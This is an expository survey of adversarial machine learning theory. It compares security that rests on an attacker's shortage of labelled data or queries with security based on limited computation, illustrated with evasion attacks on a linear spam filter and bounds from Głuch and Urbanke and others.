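# Security that assumes an attacker cannot cheaply learn a classifier, compared with security that assumes limited computing power

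## What an attacker may lack: data, queries or computing time

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with mail or a malware scanner does with files. Most classifiers now learn their sorting rule from labelled examples, and people who profit from a classifier's mistakes look for inputs that cause them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) groups the attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

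A proof that a defence works usually has to assume that the attacker lacks something. Modern cryptography mostly assumes a lack of computing time. An attacker could break a cipher by trying every key, but the search would take too long. Some defences of classifiers instead assume a lack of information. The attacker may compute for as long as it likes, but has too few labelled examples, or too few chances to try inputs on the classifier, to learn what the attack requires.

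### The classifier and its errors

Write $f$ for the target classifier, the deployed model that the attacker wants to fool, and $h$ for the ground truth, the function that gives the correct label of every input. Inputs arrive at random from a data distribution $D$. For a mail provider, $D$ is the mix of messages that comes in. The error set of $f$ is

$$E(f)=\{x : f(x)\neq h(x)\},$$

and the error (or risk) of $f$ is the probability that a random input from $D$ lands in that set. A low error does not mean an empty error set. Ordinary senders may almost never write the messages in $E(f)$, but an attacker can write them on purpose.

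An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that $f$ misclassifies it. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) describes a common case, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. A human reader still sees an advertisement, so $h$ has not changed, but the filter lets the message through.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) distinguishes two definitions of an error. One compares $f$'s output on the altered input with the correct label of that input, and the other compares it with the correct label of the original. The two definitions agree for padded spam, but they differ when the alteration changes what the input is, as when a few pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The error set above uses the first definition.

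Suppose a filter turns each message into a vector $x$ of 1,000 numbers, such as the frequencies of 1,000 words. The filter is linear, meaning that it has a vector $w$ of weights, one for each number, and a threshold $T$, and blocks the message when $w\cdot x > T$. Lowd and Meek use the same definition in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and point out that many spam filters are linear. Suppose also that some linear rule with unknown weights gives the correct labels. Real mail doesn't fit a linear rule this neatly, but the assumption makes the arithmetic possible.

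An attacker with white-box access can read the weights and the threshold, while one with black-box access can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Vassilev's NIST presentation also includes a gray-box category for partial knowledge. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat white-box and black-box access as two ends of a single scale, the number of queries the attacker may make. As that number grows without bound, the black-box attacker learns $f$ exactly.

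### What it takes to learn the filter

The standard theory of learning from random examples is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives inputs drawn from $D$, each with its correct label. For every distribution and every ground truth in the class under study, it must produce a classifier with error at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of producing a filter that mislabels at most one message in a thousand on average. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that makes this possible.

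In the worst case, sample complexity depends on the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so here $d=3$. For linear classifiers over $n$ features, $d=n+1$, which gives 1,001 for the spam filter. For example, linear filters can label the blank message and the thousand one-word messages in every possible way.

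Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, prove that the sample complexity of linear classifiers is

$$\Theta\left(\frac{n}{\epsilon}+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the expression is right from above and below up to constant factors. They also prove that a well-known algorithm, the support vector machine, attains it. For the filter at error 0.001, the first term (in effect $d/\epsilon$) is about a million. The second is about 4,600 at $\delta=0.01$, so confidence costs very little next to accuracy.

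An example shows why a learner may need so many messages. Suppose that blank messages make up 99.6% of the mail and the thousand one-word messages share the remaining 0.4% equally. Every combination of labels is possible, so the label of one such message gives no information about the others. The learner can only guess the label of a word it has not seen, and it will be wrong half the time. To get its overall error down to 0.1%, it must therefore have seen about half the words. Each word appears about four times in a million messages, so this takes roughly 170,000 messages. This is about a sixth of the nominal million, a difference allowed by the qualification "up to constant factors".

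The attacker's error also depends on the choice of learner. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, show that a linear classifier can fit all $m$ training examples and still have error of order $(n/m)\ln(m/n)$ on an unfavourable distribution. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a million examples, the logarithm is about 7, so an attacker who accepts any filter that fits the data may have an error rate nearer to 0.007 than to 0.001.

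All of these arguments assume the worst case for the learner, which favours the defender. For security, learning must be hard on the actual mail, not just on a contrived mixture of one-word messages. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, concede that their own defence has this limitation, because the PAC guarantee is only an upper bound and VC theory need not be tight for the distributions people meet in practice.

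The number of examples is also a separate matter from the time needed to process them. In Gourdeau's terms a class is statistically efficiently learnable if a polynomial number of examples suffices, and computationally efficiently learnable if the running time is polynomial as well. For the linear filter only the examples are scarce. A million messages of 1,000 numbers each is a billion numbers, an ordinary load for one machine, whereas an attacker without the messages gains nothing from more machines. The imbalance can also run the other way. Rules that join three lists of conditions by "or", where a list applies if all its conditions hold, take only polynomially many examples to learn. Yet no polynomial-time algorithm can always output a rule of that same form, unless a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false. (A learner that may output a broader type of formula escapes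 the difficulty.)

So far the learner has had to take whatever examples come. A membership query lets it choose an input and ask for the label. For example, a spammer can open an account with the provider, send it a message consisting of the word "invoice", and check whether the message reaches the inbox. An equivalence query proposes a whole classifier and asks for an input that it mislabels, as when a company gives a draft filter to a tester, who returns a message it got wrong. Random labelled examples can stand in for equivalence queries, which would otherwise seem impractical. If the draft filter mislabels a fraction $\epsilon$ of mail, it takes about $1/\epsilon$ random messages to find an error.

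With either type of query, the label can come from the inbox test, which reveals $f(x)$, or from a human reader who judges the message and supplies $h(x)$. One can be far harder to obtain than the other, and the difficulty of obtaining random examples is a poor guide to either. For numerical features, Lowd and Meek recover the weights of a linear classifier to any desired accuracy with a polynomial number of membership queries, using a binary search along each feature in turn. If each search takes twenty queries, recovering the filter's thousand weights takes about 20,000.

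### Why defenders look for a limit

For some tasks, no classifier can withstand every attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) cites results showing that, for well-behaved theoretical distributions, small changes can move almost every input into the error set, the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. This happens because, in many dimensions, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set whose own probability is not vanishingly small. If the filter's 1,000 features were independent standard Gaussian variables, a typical input would have length about 32. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, 99% of inputs would then lie within distance 5.4 of the error set of *any* classifier with error 0.001. A better training method would help only if it lowered the error by a very large factor. Garg and colleagues note,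 though, that these results do not settle the matter for images or voice, whose distributions nobody can yet describe precisely.

Gourdeau shows that when $f$'s output is compared with the correct label of the altered input, no non-trivial class of classifiers is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can change only one bit of the input.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to constant factors, whatever alterations the attacker may make. But the learner must know in advance which alterations are possible for each input, and spammers don't disclose theirs. Success is also measured against a fixed family of classifiers. If every classifier in the family is easy to fool, a learner can match the best of them and still be easy to fool. The impossibility results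 therefore still hold, because the theorem only limits how much data robust learning needs where robustness is attainable.

### Three different limits

A **sample-limited attacker** has too few correctly labelled examples to learn the ground truth $h$ accurately. In Głuch and Urbanke's 2021 model, this attacker may see $f$ in full. For the spam filter, the attacker has the weights, the threshold, some labelled mail and unlimited computing time.

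A lack of labelled data matters even to an attacker who already has the filter, because the weights show which messages $f$ lets through, but not which of those are really spam. An attacker who could learn a classifier $g$ with much lower error than $f$ could look for inputs on which the two disagree. If $f$ has error 0.001 and $g$ has error 0.0001, at least nine tenths of the errors of $f$, by probability, lie in the region of disagreement. Learning such a $g$ takes on the order of ten million labelled messages in the worst case. If $g$ had error 0.001, the guarantee would disappear, since $g$ might be $f$ itself. Głuch and Urbanke build a defence on the assumption that the attacker cannot learn a classifier much more accurate than $f$.

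The model doesn't fit a human spammer well, because he can read and so knows the correct label of any message he writes. It better suits a program that generates many variants without anybody checking them.

A **query-limited attacker** can query the target classifier only a fixed number of times. In the 2020 paper, Głuch and Urbanke let this attacker know the distribution, the ground truth and the training algorithm. Against the spam filter, it would know exactly what people regard as spam and how the provider trained the filter, but not the weights or the messages in the training set. The training set must stay secret because, if training involves no randomness, an attacker who has the set can rerun the training and obtain $f$ without any queries.

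The attacker may ask $q$ questions of the form "does $f$ block this message?", choosing each based on earlier answers. It must then commit to a rule for altering messages by no more than a given distance. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible white-box attack. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ that achieves this with probability 0.99 over the training sets. Głuch and Urbanke prove lower bounds on the query complexity for a few synthetic tasks.

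Sample-limited and query-limited attackers are both learning-limited: they lack information, and no amount of computing time makes up for it. A **computation-limited attacker** has the information but not the time to use it. Garg and colleagues define security against it through a game, as cryptographers do. A challenger trains $f$ on random examples, draws a fresh input $x$, and gives the attacker $x$ together with the ability to query $f$. The attacker wins by returning a slightly altered $x'$ that $f$ mislabels. The classifier is computationally robust if no attacker that runs in polynomial time wins much more often than some base rate. (Queries take time, so such an attacker can make only polynomially many of them.)

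Limited computing time does not protect the linear spam filter. An attacker who has the weights needs only one pass over 1,000 numbers to find the feature with the largest weight relative to how undesirable the change is to the attacker, and then changes that feature until the message passes. The attack may be easy even when a related problem is hard. Lowd and Meek show that if the features record only whether a word occurs, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But the spammer does not need to solve that problem. When all changes are equally undesirable, polynomially many queries are enough to find a message that gets through with at most twice as many changes as necessary. A defender who wants security from limited computing time has to make the attack itself computationally hard, as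 Garg and colleagues do by attaching digital signatures to the inputs.

A defence that relies on a learning limit works only if the attack requires labelled examples or queries that the attacker lacks. If that condition holds, the next question is how much protection the limit gives compared with a limit on computing time. By the PAC bound, an attacker who wants a tenth of the error needs about ten times the data, whereas adding ten bits to the key of a cipher whose only weakness is exhaustive search makes it about a thousand times harder to break.

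## Attackers who cannot learn the correct labels accurately

Most defences against adversarial examples limit how the attacker may alter an input, for instance by capping the change to each feature. A classifier that resists one kind of change is often still vulnerable to others. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues allowed any change, but their defender sees the test inputs in advance and may refuse to classify some of them. Głuch and Urbanke also allow any change in their 2021 preprint, but their defender can do neither. They instead assume that the attacker is sample-limited, meaning it has too few samples to learn the correct labels accurately.

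### Attackers who return typical errors

In this model an attacker is a procedure $A$ that takes the target classifier $f$ and an input $x$ drawn from $D$, and returns an input of its own choice. The attacker is strong against $f$ if

$$A(f,x)\;\sim\;D\,|\,E(f),$$

meaning that its outputs have exactly the distribution of the errors that $f$ makes in ordinary use. If four in ten of the messages that a filter mislabels are fake invoices, then four in ten of the messages from a strong attacker must be fake invoices too. Such an attacker does the work of an equivalence query, and the error it returns is a random one. With only two labels, the defender also learns the correct label, because it must be the one that $f$ did not give.

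Głuch and Urbanke, in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, call the same attacker "restricted". Both names make sense, because the attacker must produce new errors for as long as the defender asks but cannot choose which ones. An attacker that returns the same error every time does not qualify, and a defender could learn nothing from it beyond that one input.

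In each round of the game, the defender shows a classifier $f_t$. The attacker may draw one labelled example from $D$, and then returns an input $x_t$. The defender may use everything it has seen so far. The attacker has unlimited computing time but follows the same rule in every round.

The contrived mail from the previous section, in which 99.6% of messages are blank and a thousand one-word messages share the rest, shows how much the defender can gain. Suppose the first filter mislabels half of the words, giving it an error of 0.002. Each answer from a strong attacker is a word the filter mislabels, which the defender then corrects, so 250 answers halve the error to 0.001. Reaching that error by learning from random mail took roughly 170,000 messages. If the one-word messages were a hundred times rarer and the defender wanted a hundred times less error, learning from random mail would take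 17 million messages, but 250 answers would still be enough.

### How the defender learns from the attacks

The one-word example is easy because the defender can correct one word without affecting the rest. In general, a new rule that fixes some errors will introduce others.

Głuch and Urbanke start from an ideal procedure that would avoid this. Suppose the defender has a classifier $c_1$ with error $\eta$. The defender asks for about $d$ errors of $c_1$ and trains a second classifier $c_2$ that fits them. By the PAC bound, $c_2$ is then right on at least half of the error set of $c_1$. If the defender could use $c_2$ inside that error set and $c_1$ everywhere else, the error would fall to $\eta/2$. Each halving takes about $d$ answers, so reaching error $\epsilon$ takes about $d\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. But the defender doesn't know where the error set is. If it did, it could remove every error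 by reversing $c_1$ there.

It also cannot use $c_2$ everywhere, because $c_1$ gets every returned input wrong, so a rule that always does the opposite of $c_1$ fits all of them. For a linear filter, reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold gives such a rule, except for messages exactly on the threshold. A program searching for a linear filter that fits the returned errors might well find that one.

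The actual scheme takes a vote over a long series of classifiers $c_1, c_2, \dots$, all from the same class of VC dimension $d$. Write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$. The vote on an input $x$ starts at $V_1(x)=c_1(x)$, and each later classifier moves it by two:

$$V_i(x)=\min\bigl(B,\ \max(-B,\ V_{i-1}(x)+2c_i(x))\bigr).$$

The sign of $V_i(x)$ is the defender's current label for $x$, and its absolute value measures confidence. The cap $B$ is an odd number that grows roughly in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Without a cap, confidence could keep growing in a region where the label is wrong. A message that had collected 300 wrong votes would need about 300 right ones before its label changed. With a cap of 81, it would need at most 41 right votes in a row.

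To train the next classifier, the defender first asks for a sample of the current vote's errors. Then, for each confidence level $1, 3, 5, \dots, B$, it makes a copy of the vote with the labels flipped for every input at that level, and asks for a sample of the copy's errors. At that level, the copy is wrong exactly where the vote was right, so a strong attacker returns inputs that the defender already classifies correctly, mixed with errors from other levels. The new classifier has to fit all the samples together, so it can't fix old errors by misclassifying inputs that the vote got right.

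Each sample contains about $dB^4$ inputs. By the PAC bound, the new classifier then errs on only about one in $B^4$ of the inputs from each of these distributions, and over some $B^3$ steps the votes drift towards the correct labels. Multiplying the steps by the roughly $B/2$ samples in each step and by the size of a sample gives a total of order $dB^8$, or $d\log^8(1/\epsilon)$. A much smaller doubly logarithmic term remains, and Głuch and Urbanke round up to a ninth power. For every $\epsilon$ below $1/32$, the scheme reaches error $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

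$$O\bigl((d+\log(1/\delta))\,\log^9(1/\epsilon)\bigr)$$

answers, whatever the distribution. Bshouty and Gavinsky had combined classifiers in a related way in 2002, but their technique applied directly gives nothing better than $d/\epsilon$, which is the PAC rate.

### From a learning theorem to a defence

The result about attackers follows from running this scheme with the attacker in place of the equivalence queries. With probability at least $2/3$, within $O(d\,\mathrm{polylog}(1/\epsilon))$ rounds, either the defender has a classifier with error at most $\epsilon$, or it has shown the attacker a classifier against which the attacker was not strong. Here "polylog" stands for some fixed power of the logarithm.

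This can be read as a defence by treating the attacker and defender together as a single learner, which takes in at most one labelled example per round and outputs a classifier. If the attacker is strong against every classifier it sees, this learner reaches error $\epsilon$ with $d\,\mathrm{polylog}(1/\epsilon)$ random examples. But for some distributions every learner needs on the order of $d/\epsilon$ examples, which is far more once $\epsilon$ is small enough. On those distributions, an attacker that knows nothing about $h$ beyond its examples in the game must therefore fail to be strong against at least one of the classifiers.

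A very simple attacker shows how much knowledge that is. It takes labelled mail from $D$, runs $f$ on each message, and sends the first one that $f$ gets wrong. This attacker is exactly strong. Against a filter with error $\eta$ it uses up $1/\eta$ messages per answer on average. Suppose it played against the ideal halving procedure, with $d=1{,}000$, until the error fell from one half to about 0.001. It would need about $1{,}000\times(2+4+\dots+512)$ messages, or roughly a million, which is the PAC figure again. The rule of one example per round keeps this attacker out of the game, and the security assumption amounts to saying that a real attacker doesn't have the million labelled messages either. (The query-limited attacker of Głuch and Urbanke's other paper has the opposite problem, since it knows $h$ but not $f$.)

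### How many attacks the scheme needs

The argument only works if the game is shorter than ordinary learning. For $d=1{,}000$, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds compare as follows.

| Target error $\epsilon$ | Proven: $d\log^9(1/\epsilon)$ | PAC learning: $d/\epsilon$ | Conjectured: $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{6}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{14}$ | $10^{9}$ | $2\times10^{4}$ |
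| $4\times10^{-16}$ | $2.4\times10^{18}$ | $2.4\times10^{18}$ | $5\times10^{4}$ |

At an error of 0.001, the proven bound gives no protection. A game of $10^{12}$ rounds lets the attacker draw $10^{12}$ labelled examples, a million times as many as it needs to learn $h$ to that accuracy. The proven bound becomes the smaller of the two only below an error of about $4\times10^{-16}$. A filter with that error rate would make one mistake in about 75 years if it handled a million messages a second. Using the eighth power that the proof actually reaches raises the threshold to about $8\times10^{-14}$, which is still impractical.

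Constants raise the number of answers the published algorithm needs by more than they raise the PAC figure. The algorithm computes its cap from an error much smaller than $\epsilon$, and for $\epsilon=0.001$ the cap is 81. If every unspecified constant is one, the algorithm needs about $10^{18}$ answers and shows the attacker about 22 million different classifiers. For PAC learning, a standard bound in *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022), which has explicit constants and covers any learner that fits its data, gives about $10^8$ examples.

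Głuch and Urbanke expect the true number of answers to be $O(d\log(1/\epsilon))$, the rate of the ideal halving procedure. At an error of 0.001, that would be a hundredth of the PAC figure. Nobody appears to have proved a bound closer to this for an unknown distribution. In *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2024), Salmon, Strelchuk and Gur use the scheme in a quantum learning algorithm and keep the ninth power. They also point out that removing a single logarithm from the ordinary PAC bound took 27 years. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026), Braverman, Livni and colleagues still cite the 2021 result for learners that don't know how the errors are distributed.

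Braverman and colleagues' own bounds are tighter but use a different measure of richness, the Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner by choosing inputs one at a time, as long as some rule in the class agrees with all the answers. It can be much larger than the VC dimension. Rules that cut a line at a single point have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always pick another point in the interval where the cut may still lie. For finite classes, Braverman and colleagues prove that a learner who knows how the errors are generated needs at most a number of random errors proportional to the Littlestone dimension, whatever the target. In each round, the learner can choose a rule such that, with probability at least one half, the error it gets back lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by one. For classifiers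 with $k$ labels, where an error no longer reveals the correct label, their bound grows by a factor of $k\log k$, which is about 660 for a hundred labels.

Infinite classes are harder to learn. Suppose that exactly one word is spam, and that the possible words are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each half as common as the one before. If the spam word is very rare, almost every error shows only that the learner's latest guess was wrong, and there is no limit to the number of such errors. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) avoids this problem by also choosing the target at random. The expected number of answers is then about $d+\log(1/\epsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the Littlestone dimension.

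Filters that run on real machines have only finitely many settings. If each of the filter's 1,001 numbers takes 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32{,}032}$ linear filters. Suppose that one of them is the ground truth. The defender can then show the attacker the majority vote of all the filters that are consistent with the errors seen so far. Each genuine error rules out at least half of these filters, so the vote is always right after at most 32,032 errors. This bound is well below a million, and it holds even if the errors are not typical. The single-box argument therefore already works at an error of 0.001. An attacker that knows only its examples cannot, in the worst case, keep finding a genuine error every time.

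The drawback of this method is computing time. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) proves a similar logarithmic bound but notes that finding the majority can mean going through every remaining rule in every round. In Głuch and Urbanke's scheme, the defender only has to find one linear filter at a time that fits a sample. So the saving in examples exists at everyday error rates, but the defender might have to do an enormous computation to get it with the method used in the proof.

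### What an attacker can do without being strong

Suppose that somebody proved the conjectured bound. The theorem would still promise less than a defender wants, whichever way the game ends.

If it ends with a classifier of error at most $\epsilon$, the defender has gained accuracy, which does not guarantee robustness. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, an error of 0.001 left 99% of inputs within distance 5.4 of the error set. Lowering the error by twelve orders of magnitude, to $4\times10^{-16}$, increases that distance only to about 10.4, so the attacker has to go at most about twice as far.

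If the game ends the other way, the attacker was not strong against some classifier. This can be a weak conclusion, because the definition requires two distributions to be identical, and an attacker fails it if its answers deviate even slightly from the natural distribution of errors. However, if an attacker's answers differ from typical errors with probability $\eta$ per round, the chance that a game of $N$ rounds turns out differently is at most $N\eta$, so the argument still excludes attackers whose discrepancy is well below $1/N$. But with $N=10^{12}$, it does not exclude an attacker whose answers differ once in a billion rounds.

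The defender doesn't know which classifier the attacker failed against, either. It could be one of the spoiled copies, which nobody would deploy. To find out, the defender would need a test that distinguishes the attacker's inputs from natural errors, and Głuch and Urbanke do not build one. The defender would also have few natural errors to compare the attacks with, because at an error rate of 0.001 it has to label about a thousand messages to find one.

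Attackers who are not strong can still do plenty of harm. A strong attacker would have to return all kinds of a spam filter's errors in their natural proportion, including newsletters that it wrongly blocks. A spammer only wants spam that gets through, and one template that works may be all he needs. Errors that are rare in ordinary mail can also be common among the messages that an attacker can choose to send. In the example of one-word mail, where learning is as hard as it can be, a filter with error 0.001 mislabels 250 of the thousand words. An attacker with no labelled examples who sends words at random therefore hits an error one time in four.

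Nor does real mail have to be as hard to learn as the one-word mail. If actual spam and legitimate mail form two well-separated groups, a few dozen labelled messages might be enough to tell them apart. Głuch and Urbanke reply that their scheme is a booster, which works with any learner and not just at the rates of VC theory. If a learner needs $Q(\epsilon)$ examples to reach error $\epsilon$, the scheme needs about

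$$Q(1/16)\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(1/\epsilon)$$

answers to reach the same error. That is an improvement whenever $Q$ grows faster than the polylog factor as $\epsilon$ shrinks. They consider this reasonable, since a learner needs about $1/\epsilon$ examples just to see one error of a classifier that accurate.

The reply supports the theoretical argument more than the concrete numbers. If $Q$ grows like $1/\epsilon$, lowering the error from $1/16$ to 0.001 multiplies $Q$ by about 63, while the polylog factor in the proof is at least a hundred million. The learner must also do well on every distribution that arises in the game. These distributions consist largely of messages that earlier filters got wrong, and a learner that does well on ordinary mail may do badly on them. The booster argument concerns how fast the defender learns with help, but if real mail is easy to learn from a small sample,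 the attacker can learn it too.

Głuch and Urbanke also point to an experiment by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), which they repeated on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The experimenters use a generative model to help find adversarial examples that still look like real pictures from the collection, then train a classifier on them. For most sizes of the training set, this classifier made fewer errors on new pictures than it did after ordinary training or the usual adversarial training. The success rate of such attacks also fell faster. This fits the claim that a classifier learns more from typical errors than from random examples, although Głuch and Urbanke admit that the errors in the experiment don't have exactly the distribution that the theorem requires, and that the training algorithm is probably different too. The experiment has little bearing on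 whether an attacker would find learning hard, because the experimenters play the attacker themselves and start each attack from a picture whose label they already have.

They say that the result does not give a provable defence in real-world settings, and present it as a new point of view that might lead to such a defence with further study.

### Attackers who already know the label

Głuch and Urbanke argue that a defender has to assume some limit on an attacker's ability to learn $h$. They consider an attacker that already has a classifier $g$ with almost no error. Given an input $x$, it searches the region where $f$ and $g$ disagree and picks the input there that is closest to $x$ in meaning. They concede that $f$ is indefensible against this attacker if errors of $f$ lie close to most inputs.

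For many tasks, though, anyone who can read or see has this knowledge. A spammer who pads an advertisement he wrote himself knows that it is still spam. He only has to find out whether $f$ lets the new version through, which he can do with the filter's weights or a test account. He doesn't need to work out the whole region of disagreement, which he couldn't do in his head. He never learns $h$ from examples, so how many examples that would take doesn't matter to him. The same is true of someone who writes a malicious program, or who alters a photograph of a stop sign while making sure that people still recognise it.

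The assumption that attackers cannot learn the correct labels accurately only partly fits a program that sends out variants with nobody checking them. If every alteration the program can make is known to preserve the label, as padding does, then every variant of a spam message is spam and nobody needs to check. A shortage of labelled data hinders the attacker only when the alterations can change the label, for instance when the program rewrites a message so freely that the offer might disappear.

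A strong attacker would also need time to label messages by reading them. If a person takes five seconds per message, finding one typical error of a filter with an error rate of 0.001 takes about 83 minutes. A million labels take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, which an organisation could pay for. For ten million labels, one person would need about seven years. That would be expensive, but far less work than breaking a cipher.

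The assumption is more plausible where nobody can tell the correct label by looking at the input. It takes a laboratory test to establish whether a new compound is toxic, and years to find out whether a borrower will repay a loan. Attackers in such fields can't easily construct inputs whose correct label they know. But many of them don't care what the correct label is. A manufacturer that wants a screening model to pass its compound needs the output "safe", whether or not the compound is safe, and a loan applicant just wants the loan. These attackers only need to study $f$.

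The remaining attackers profit from the classifier's errors. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to sort applicants into low and high risks, and a broker earns money by sending it high-risk applicants whom the classifier will label low risk. The broker gains nothing from applicants who really are low risk, so he has to know where the classifier is wrong, which requires a better estimate of the risk than the insurer has. He may be unable to get one if the insurer holds far more claims data than anyone else. A rival insurer with more data would not have this difficulty, and an applicant who knows of an illness he hasn't declared can beat the classifier in his own case without any data. The broker's position also improves over time, because each policy that ends gives him another labelled example.

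## Attackers who must learn the target from its answers

An attacker who knows the correct labels still has to find inputs that the target classifier $f$ gets wrong. If the attacker can't read the weights, they have to submit inputs and see how $f$ classifies them. The number of submissions an attack needs matters because a defender can charge for them or close accounts that send too many. Researchers have proved that every attacker of a certain kind needs many submissions for a few artificial tasks, but that a moderate number is enough for linear filters and some broader classes of classifiers.

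### Why few answers allow only few attacks

Głuch and Urbanke (2020) define query complexity as the number of yes-or-no questions that a query-limited attacker who doesn't know the training sample needs to ask to do half the damage of the best white-box attack. The damage is the fraction of inputs that the attacker's rule for altering them moves into the error set $E(f)$. The attacker must ask all its questions before choosing this rule, as in experiments where attackers train a surrogate model on the target's answers and then prepare their attacks using only the surrogate.

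The lower bound comes from counting the rules the attacker could end up with. Its first question is always the same, and each later question depends only on the earlier answers. Each answer has at most two possible values, so there are at most $2^q$ possible sequences of $q$ answers. The attacker chooses one rule for each sequence, so it can produce at most $2^q$ different rules, however long it computes between questions.

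Now take a single rule, fixed in advance, and ask for what fraction of the possible training sets it would do half the white-box damage. Let $s$ be the highest such fraction that any rule achieves. Each of the attacker's rules works for at most a fraction $s$ of the training sets, so together they work for at most $2^q s$. An attacker that succeeds with probability 0.99 must therefore have

$$2^q s\ \ge\ 0.99,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{0.99}{s}.$$

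If the best fixed rule works for one training set in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 questions, and may need more because answers rarely split the possibilities in half. To prove that an attack takes 1,000 questions, a defender has to show that no fixed rule works for more than about one training set in $2^{1000}$. This requires the errors of $f$ to depend on the training sample in an enormous number of ways. Głuch and Urbanke summarise this with the rule of thumb that the more entropy (unpredictability) there is in the decision boundary, the better. The decision boundary is the border between inputs that $f$ labels differently.

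A language model's reply can reveal more than one bit. For these models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) puts the minimum number of queries at $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ divided by the number of bits each reply leaks about the attacker's target, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated chance of failure. This minimum can't hold in every case, because one reply may completely reveal a yes-or-no secret.

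### Two artificial tasks with large bounds

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke study it on points from two parallel lines in the plane, each of length $m$, where the label records which line a point lies on. There are about $2m$ training points, so neighbours on a line are one unit apart on average. Some gaps are wide by chance, and in the middle of a wide gap the closest training example may lie on the opposite line, so the classifier gives the wrong label. The attacker may move each input by a tenth of the distance between the lines.

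The training points fall independently, so learning about one gap doesn't help the attacker with the next. A rule fixed in advance will suit some gaps, but the probability that it suits nearly all of them shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. The counting bound depends on the logarithm of this probability, so the attacker needs a number of questions proportional to $m$, and therefore to the size of the training set.

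The theorem applies only to an attacker who wants nearly all of the white-box damage. Suppose the lines are one unit apart. By a rough calculation, an attacker who makes no queries and moves every input straight towards the other line already does about nine tenths of that damage, so the bound concerns only the remaining tenth. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who wants a single error. About one in eight of the inputs moved this way ends up with the wrong label, so such an attacker needs about eight attempts on average, however large the training set is.

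The number of questions also depends heavily on the classifier. If the defender separates the two lines with a straight line instead, the attacker can find two points on it with two binary searches, however large the training set is. A support vector machine, which puts the straight line midway between the classes, is still a better defence than nearest neighbours, because it leaves no errors within the attacker's reach once $m$ is large enough. Głuch and Urbanke mention this as a degenerate case with query complexity zero, although it would be the best result available to a defender. Query complexity measures how hard the errors are to find, so a classifier can score well on it by having many errors in unpredictable places.

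Their other example uses two spheres with the same centre in $d$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier, which has to tell which sphere a point lies on, is a quadratic network, a small neural network that squares weighted sums of its inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment by Gilmer and colleagues with $d=500$ and a million training examples, such a network had an estimated error of $10^{-20}$, yet moving inputs by about 0.18 made it misclassify half of them. The data look the same from every direction, so an attacker who knows only the task can't predict where the ellipsoid bulges.

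Głuch and Urbanke prove a bound for a simplified version, in which the errors form a single cap that covers 1% of one of the spheres and points in a random direction. An attacker who wants nearly all of the damage needs on the order of $d$ questions, and an attack of that order exists. They conjecture that real quadratic networks are at least as hard to attack. Since an ellipsoid has about $d^2$ parameters, they expect an attack with about $d^2$ questions to succeed. For $d=500$, ignoring constants, an attacker would then need between 500 and 250,000 questions.

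Neither task resembles mail or photographs, and the extension of the nearest-neighbour result to higher dimensions is also a conjecture. A more general theorem in the same paper covers any training algorithm that spreads its errors evenly over the possible training sets. Suppose that $f$ has error at most $\delta$, that the attacker could make a fraction $\eta$ of inputs go wrong with full knowledge of $f$, and that no point within reach has a probability above $C\delta$ of receiving the wrong label. Then the query complexity is at least

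$$\log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}.$$

This bound grows with accuracy, but very slowly. For the spam filter of the earlier sections, with error 0.001 and 99% of inputs within the attacker's reach, it gives nine questions in the favourable case $C=1$. An error of $10^{-20}$ with half the inputs in reach gives 64. To add one question to the guarantee, the defender has to halve the error, which by the PAC bound takes about twice the training data.

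### Attackers who may not miss anything

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, define a successful attacker much more strictly than Głuch and Urbanke, whose attacker can give up on half of the vulnerable inputs. The attacker that Ashtiani and colleagues call perfect receives a set of points and must find a successful alteration for every point that has one. The number of queries it makes is a function of how many points it attacks.

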